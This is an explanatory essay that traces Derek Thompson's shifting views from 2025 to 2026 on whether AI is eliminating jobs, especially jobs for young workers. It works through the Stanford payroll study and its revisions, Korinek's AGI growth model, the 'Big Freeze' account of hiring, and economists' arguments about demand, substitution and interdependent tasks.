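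The economists divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning how far a language model could help with or perform their tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen in highly exposed occupations such as software development and customer service. It had held steady or grown among older workers and in less exposed occupations. Employment of young home health aides, whose work is mostly physical and in person, had grown faster.

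A weakness of such comparisons is that exposed workers may simply have worked for firms that were in trouble. To deal with this, the economists compared jobs inside the same firm. In simplified form, their model is

log E[y(f, q, t)] = a(f, t) + b(f, q) + c(q, t)

where E[y(f, q, t)] is the expected number of young workers in firm f and exposure group q in month t. The term a captures anything that affects the whole firm in that month, and b captures the firm's usual mix of jobs. If rising interest rates make a bank cut all its hiring equally, a falls and c does not change. The term c is what remains, the change in each exposure group relative to the least exposed one. By July 2025, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs had declined by 13 percent on this measure.

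Thompson wrote that these workers had "experienced a 13 percent decline in employment", which sounds as if one job in eight had disappeared. In their interview, Chandar more precisely described it as a decline relative to the least exposed jobs. Suppose a firm starts with 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in unexposed ones, and a few years later has 100 in the exposed jobs and 115 in the others. Employment in the exposed jobs is 13 percent lower than if it had kept pace (100/115 is about 0.87), but the firm has dismissed nobody and employs 15 more young people than before. In the actual data, employment in the most exposed jobs did fall, but the 13 percent figure doesn't measure by how much.

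The most suggestive result was that young workers' employment fell substantially in occupations where people mostly handed whole tasks to AI, such as accounting and software engineering, but not where they mostly used it as an assistant. A general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously produce that difference. The distinction came from Anthropic's classification of conversations with its model Claude. Erik Brynjolfsson suggested, though he called it speculative, that language models learn what people have written down, which is also much of what students learn in class, while older workers rely more on unwritten knowledge.

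"This is not a causal test, to be clear," Brynjolfsson told Thompson. The researchers had not chosen which firms got AI and which did not. Comparing jobs within a firm accounts for shocks to the whole firm, but some other change could have affected exposed occupations in many firms at once. The payroll records also did not include which firms used AI. A firm that hired fewer young programmers might have used AI to do their work, or might only have expected to do so soon.

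Thompson moved back toward what he called his initial gut instinct. He described the paper as "the single most compelling evidence" that AI was already affecting young workers. But he wrote only that "just maybe" AI was warping their job market, and he expected the debate to change direction several more times. That seems a fair response. The paper answered the objection that earlier data were too coarse, but it did not strengthen the recent-grad gap as evidence of AI's effect, because much of that gap still came too early for AI to explain.

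### The study in 2026

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a note published in February 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded to two common criticisms. One was that higher interest rates had caused the decline. They found that the occupations most exposed to AI tended to be less sensitive to interest rates than others, such as those in construction, although their measure of sensitivity didn't distinguish younger workers from older ones.

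They conceded more to the other criticism, which was about timing. Once they controlled for changes affecting whole firms, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. They attributed the earlier decline at least partly to causes other than AI. A start in 2024 is arguably more believable, since firms need time to adopt a new tool, but then charts of young programmers' jobs falling right after ChatGPT's release overstate AI's effect. The decline had continued, reaching about 16 percent by October 2025.

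The August 2026 revision of the paper extended the data to June 2026 and gave a new figure of 19 percent. This isn't comparable with the earlier figures of 13 and 16 percent, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues had switched to a simpler measure without the comparison within firms. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a shortfall of 19 percent. By the same measure, the shortfall had widened from 15 percent in July 2025.

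There was still no economy-wide displacement. Total employment in the sample rose about 6 percent over the period, and even the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by about 4 percent. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses. The gap came from reduced hiring, and young workers in exposed jobs were not leaving or losing them at a higher rate than before. Layoff counts don't include people who were never hired, so this kind of decline is easy to miss and hard to attribute.

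Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations. The gap remained when they left out technology firms, and it shrank only a little when they accounted for remote work. Other researchers using online professional profiles, however, had found that remote work explained much of the link with AI. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and then declined, but by November 2022 they were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs. They have since fallen well below it.

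Accounting for education made a bigger difference. The gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 18 percentage points, and it halved to 9 when the researchers accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. It's hard to know which number is better. If the pandemic damaged young people's schooling, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason, the smaller number is better. But if AI is replacing the knowledge that colleges teach, accounting for education removes part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

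ADP's clients may also not represent the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey than the monthly one. The two estimates were close in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differed most in education, health and public administration. This comparison makes the decline in white-collar industries more credible, but any figure for the whole economy less credible.

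The comparison within firms gave a weaker result than before. In August 2025 it had shown a decline of 11.7 log points (a log point is roughly one percent) for the most exposed fifth of jobs. With better occupation codes, data through June 2026 and the original rules for choosing firms, the decline was 5.3 log points and no longer statistically significant. Under looser rules it was 6.8 and significant. The estimate for the next most exposed fifth held up under both sets of rules. The simple gap had grown in the year after Thompson changed his mind, but the evidence from within firms, which does more to rule out other causes, had become less certain.

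## October 2025 to December 2026: weighing technologists against economists

The payroll study measured what AI might already have done to young workers. In November 2025 Thompson and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, discussed what would happen to jobs and wages if AI could do nearly all mental work as well as people can. AI researchers call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Thompson had just devoted several podcast episodes to whether AI was a financial bubble. In *How Superintelligent AI Could Upend Work and Politics* he assumed instead that the AI companies were right.

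Thompson first challenged the assumption by asking why anyone should believe the people predicting AGI, since they were businessmen who had to persuade investors that they were building something enormous. Korinek agreed that AGI was still a bet but gave reasons to take it seriously. AI models had improved predictably as companies gave them more computing power, and their progress astonished him each time he wrote about using them in research. He added that the human brain shows that a network of neurons can be generally intelligent.

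The brain is evidence that AGI is possible, but not of when it might arrive. The trend in computing power is more useful for predicting timing, though Korinek admitted that such trends can suddenly stop. Neither shows how AGI would affect workers.

On that question, the two discussed mass unemployment and Baumol's cost disease, in which work that machines can't speed up gets relatively more expensive when other industries become much more productive. A haircut takes about as long as it did 50 years ago, but a barbershop has to pay enough to keep its barbers from taking other jobs.

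In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek divided the economy after AGI into a machine part and a human part. He gave the machine part what economists call AK growth, after the equation

Y = AK

where Y is output, K is the stock of machines and A is how much each unit of K produces. The interest rate settles at A − δ, where δ is the rate at which machines wear out, so people who own capital do well. Labor doesn't appear in the equation. People would earn wages in the human part by supplying what Korinek called "human touch", which would stay scarce while machine-made goods kept getting cheaper. Scarcity would hold wages up only if people still wanted a lot of human touch. Thompson discussed that with another economist six months later.

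Economists also disagree with one another. In a chart of the jobs debate, the Carnegie Endowment put Korinek among "the alarmed", alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and put another economist, Daron Acemoglu, among "the patient". The chart reduces the debate to when AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strong the forces are that create new jobs. Economists have more expertise on job creation than on what AI will be able to do.

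### Four disputes and three scenarios

In *The Doomsday Scenario for AI and Jobs* (Thompson, 2026), a newsletter post of February 13, Thompson complained that people were treating several arguments about AI as one. He separated the questions of whether AI is useful, whether it can think, whether it is a bubble, and whether it is good or bad. Answering one doesn't answer the others. AI can help a scientist compile a bibliography even if it can't think, and AI companies can sell something valuable but still fail to earn back their spending in time. That had been roughly Thompson's view for much of 2025.

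Thompson thought honest people could disagree even about whether AI was useful. Friends who wrote software told him it had transformed their work, while friends in television news and marketing had tried it repeatedly and found it disappointing. He suspected that both groups were right, because AI suits some tasks much better than others.

The rest of the post is a conversation with Josh Tyrangiel, who had written The Atlantic's cover story on AI and jobs that month. Thompson proposed three scenarios: AI might displace hardly anyone, change work significantly but slowly, or change it significantly and very fast. His example of the first was Excel, which he said had "amplified jobs" instead of destroying them. His example of the second was the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell patented in 1876 and which didn't reach half of American households until the 1940s.

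The strongest reason to expect little or slow displacement, Thompson said, was "one word: History". He added that unemployment was still under 5 percent.

Tyrangiel described how slowly factories had adopted electricity. Their owners had built them on top of steam engines and saw no reason to replace a working building. But he gave two reasons why AI might spread faster. People had to install electricity, whereas AI can help a company install more AI. And investors who had watched companies spend billions on AI wanted results. Some chief executives told him they would prefer to go slowly, but cutting jobs was the fastest way to show a return, even if the automation was imperfect. Tyrangiel said this pressure from investors worried him more than the speed of the technology.

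Thompson himself gave a reason to doubt the telephone comparison. Citing the Pew Research Center, he said 50 to 70 percent of Americans used AI every week about three years after ChatGPT's release, whereas hardly anyone had used light bulbs three years after Edison patented them. The telephone company had to run wires to each house, but people already had the phones and computers they needed to use AI. Tyrangiel's factories are a better comparison for jobs, because a firm usually has to reorganize its work before it can do without many of its employees, and that could still take years.

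Yglesias raised a broader objection on a podcast, according to Slow Boring. He argued that economists relied too heavily on 250 years of industrial experience, a small part of human history. Thompson had made a similar point in 2015 with Leontief's example of horses. The record since 1820 is good evidence that economies can find new work for people when machines take over particular tasks, but weaker evidence that they could do so if a machine could also do most of the new work.

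### The Big Freeze

In April 2026 Thompson returned to the subject of young workers in *The Job Market for Young People Is Brutal*, an interview with Rogé Karma, who covers economics for The Atlantic. Thompson said he had first thought AI was replacing young workers, then economists had persuaded him that it wasn't, others that it was, and still others that it wasn't. He called the state of the question "clear as mud". The last change reversed his tentative conclusion of August 2025 that AI was replacing young workers.

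Karma called his explanation the Big Freeze. Unemployment was close to 4 percent overall and close to 6 percent among graduates aged 22 to 27. Firms were laying off few people, but the hiring rate had fallen to its lowest level since 2010, when unemployment was near 10 percent. Thompson compared the labor market to a full hotel, which is comfortable for the guests but has no room for anyone else. Normally, when people change jobs, others move up to fill their positions, which eventually creates an opening for a beginner.

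A simple formula shows how unemployment can stay low in such a market. If a fraction s of workers lose or leave their jobs each month and a fraction f of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at

u = s / (s + f)

Suppose that each month 2 percent of workers leave or lose their jobs and 48 percent of unemployed people find one. Unemployment then settles at 4 percent, and the average search takes about two months. If both rates halve, unemployment is still 4 percent, but the average search takes about four months. Someone with a secure job might not notice the change, but a new graduate starts without a job and faces the longer search.

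The Big Freeze describes the market but leaves open why firms stopped hiring. AI could be part of the reason, so the freeze and AI are not necessarily rival explanations. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reported that human resources executives saw AI's effects more in combined roles and in hiring that firms avoided. But hiring began to slow in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so AI can't have started the slowdown.

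Later research was just as divided. Kyla, in *Is AI Going to Destroy Our Lives or Not?*, described a study of 243 million hires in four countries, which found that remote work was more likely than AI to have caused the fall in entry-level hiring. Sperling and Waldman (2026), in *The Solution to the AI Catch-22*, cited Census Bureau economists who found that graduates from the 10% of college majors most exposed to AI became less likely to find a first job after ChatGPT's release. This fits the Stanford payroll study, which used different data, but remote work could also explain it, because students in exposed majors may be heading for jobs that people can do from home.

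The freeze also doesn't affect everyone equally. Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, said that "job hugging", or staying in a job for fear of not finding another, was real but mostly confined to one part of the economy (Lichtenberg, *'People just do not want the world to change so much'*, 2026). The Roosevelt Institute's *Young Men Are Not the Ones Struggling in the Post-2024 Job Market* (2026) reported that some of the largest declines in employment since early 2025 were among older men and young women. Karma's account fits the decline among young women but not the one among older men, because a frozen market should protect older men who already have jobs.

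### The case against an AI jobs apocalypse

On May 12, 2026, Thompson released *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse*, an interview with Alex Imas, a University of Chicago economist who studies how psychology affects what people want to buy. Thompson said they would spend most of the interview explaining why they thought the predicted apocalypse was "implausible". He took a firmer position than in his February post, which had set out the cases for and against. He began by asking Imas for the best argument on the other side.

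Imas went back to David Ricardo, the British economist who concluded during the Industrial Revolution that machines could leave workers worse off. That didn't happen as Ricardo feared, but in 1989 Paul Samuelson argued in "Ricardo Was Right" that it was possible in principle. Imas thought the economist Philip Trammell had made the best modern version of the argument. In Trammell's account, AI makes existing goods cheap and creates new kinds that nobody has imagined, such as fully immersive entertainment and new foods. People spend more and more of their money on these new goods and less on anything human labor produces, until labor's share of income approaches zero.

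Trammell's argument, in which workers lose even though people keep spending, differs from the fear that spending will collapse. In an April profile of Imas for Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) described a scenario in which most jobs disappear and the remaining income goes to owners of capital who already have all they want.

Imas's reply starts with Starbucks, which automated much of its work in the early 2020s to serve customers faster and make its coffee more consistent. A few years later its chief executive decided that this had gone too far, brought back baristas and had them write customers' names on cups again. Imas concluded that some customers want a person to serve them even when a machine could do every objective part of the job.

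One company's reversal can't show how much human service people will buy once almost everything else is cheap. Imas also had evidence from experiments in which people paid sharply more for human-made things and for scarce ones, according to a summary of *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026). But a premium on one product doesn't show that such products would make up a large share of all spending.

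The size of that share depends on how readily people give up human services as machine-made goods get cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model,

spending on machine goods / spending on human services = c × (price of machine goods / price of human services)^(1 − σ)

where c is a constant that reflects people's tastes. Suppose people spend equal amounts on both, and then the relative price of machine goods falls by 90 percent. If σ is 0.5, human services grow to 76 percent of spending. If σ is 1.5, they shrink to 24 percent. Korinek's human touch earns good wages in the first case, and Trammell's workers lose out in the second. Karabarbounis and Neiman's explanation of the falling labor share depended on a similar number. Nobody can yet measure σ for goods that don't exist.

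### Rising demand and interdependent tasks

The episode summary lists two further arguments about jobs that AI only partly automates. One is that demand for these workers may rise. More efficient steam engines increased the use of coal because people found so many new uses for cheaper power, and cheaper software might likewise increase demand for programmers.

Suppose AI doubles what each programmer produces and the price of software falls by half. If ε is the percentage rise in sales for each 1 percent fall in price, the number of programmers changes by a factor of

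2^(ε − 1)

A firm with 100 programmers then needs 141 if ε is 1.5, but only 71 if ε is 0.5. Thompson's description of the episode supports the first case for now, because software engineering employment was still growing. In an interview the month before, Imas had called this elasticity the key variable, according to *Alex Imas on Why Economists Might Be Getting AI Wrong* (2026). He also warned that AI might advance faster than the economy could create replacement jobs, so he sounds less certain than the title of Thompson's episode.

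The other argument is about jobs whose tasks depend on one another. Economists call this the O-ring model, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a job has five tasks, a worker does each one correctly 90 percent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The worker succeeds 59 percent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). If AI takes over four tasks and gets each right 99 percent of the time, the success rate rises to 86 percent. The human part of the job also becomes more valuable, because doing it perfectly would now add about 10 percentage points to the success rate, up from about 7 before.

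That worker may also have time for several times as many cases, so whether the firm keeps all its staff still depends on demand. The argument reverses if AI can do the fifth task as well as the others, because the success rate without the worker is then 95 percent and the worker is the least reliable part of the process. Imas distinguished jobs by how hard their tasks are to separate. He thought radiologists need to read scans to coordinate a patient's care, so AI can't easily take over one task and leave the other. Truck driving is easier to divide into parts that firms can automate separately.

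Thompson also cited a survey of 6,000 senior executives, 70 percent of whom expected AI to add jobs or have no effect. Neither his description of the episode nor the summary identifies who conducted the survey, so the figure is hard to assess. The figure is also compatible with sizable job losses. If 70 percent of equally large firms kept all their workers and the rest cut a tenth, total employment would fall by 3 percent.

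His explanation for recent layoffs is harder to reconcile with his earlier views. Coinbase, Block and Salesforce had cut staff, and Thompson argued that many such companies had lost about a third of their stock market value and were using AI as an excuse. Some probably were, but in 2015 he had argued that firms replace workers with machines mainly when business is bad. On that theory, one would expect struggling companies to automate, so a weak share price doesn't rule out AI as a cause of the layoffs.

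### What low unemployment can and can't show

Employment figures later in 2026 supported Thompson's view of the present. Burgess (2026), in *Young people should be optimistic about AI*, reported The Economist's September estimate that AI had created about a million American jobs and destroyed about 200,000. The net gain, about half a percent of US employment, included skilled trades as well as office work. If some of those tradespeople are building data centers, their jobs may end with the construction boom. The Stanford payroll study had also found no economy-wide displacement.

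Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, wrote that almost everyone he knew in San Francisco believed AI's main economic effect was to displace workers, but that most had no concrete argument for this. His complaint is fair when applied to claims that mass displacement has already happened, but it doesn't refute forecasts about later systems, for which Trammell and Korinek give arguments.

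Low unemployment in 2026 reflects the AI that firms were using by then. It would be about as low whether the technology was about to level off or about to become able to do whole jobs. Imas expects AGI, according to the episode summary, but he gives great weight to employment being near a record high after 200,000 years of upheaval. He and the technologists disagree about whether that history applies to AGI.

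The labor economist Guy Berger (2026) made a more careful case for optimism in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*. He was reasonably confident that AI would not cause unemployment that was as bad as in 2009 to 2013 and lasted longer. He expected recessions to remain the main cause of changes in unemployment, while AI lowered wages for some workers and forced others into costly moves. He also asked what the extra output would be for if AI brought both very fast growth and mass unemployment. One possible answer, based on Korinek's equation, is that owners could use much of the output to build more machines.

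AI improved greatly between May and November. Thompson and Lee (2026) wrote in *How to Sound Like an Expert in the 5 Biggest AI Debates* that by November the leading laboratories were using their best models internally to build new AI systems and to solve Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Such gains weaken the argument from interdependent tasks, because fewer jobs have a part that only people can do. They weaken the argument from rising demand for the same reason. People may want ten times as much software, but that creates work for programmers only if AI can't supply all of it.

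The argument from human service is stronger, since a customer who wants a human barista won't be satisfied by a smarter machine. It applies less to programmers and accountants, whose customers mostly care about the result. Adoption could also remain slow. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argued that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he allowed that self-improving AI could break the usual pattern.

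Thompson is not known to have given a new verdict after May 2026. His November article with the technology journalist Timothy Lee includes "Will AI destroy millions of jobs?" among its five debates and presents both sides so that readers can argue with their relatives at Thanksgiving.
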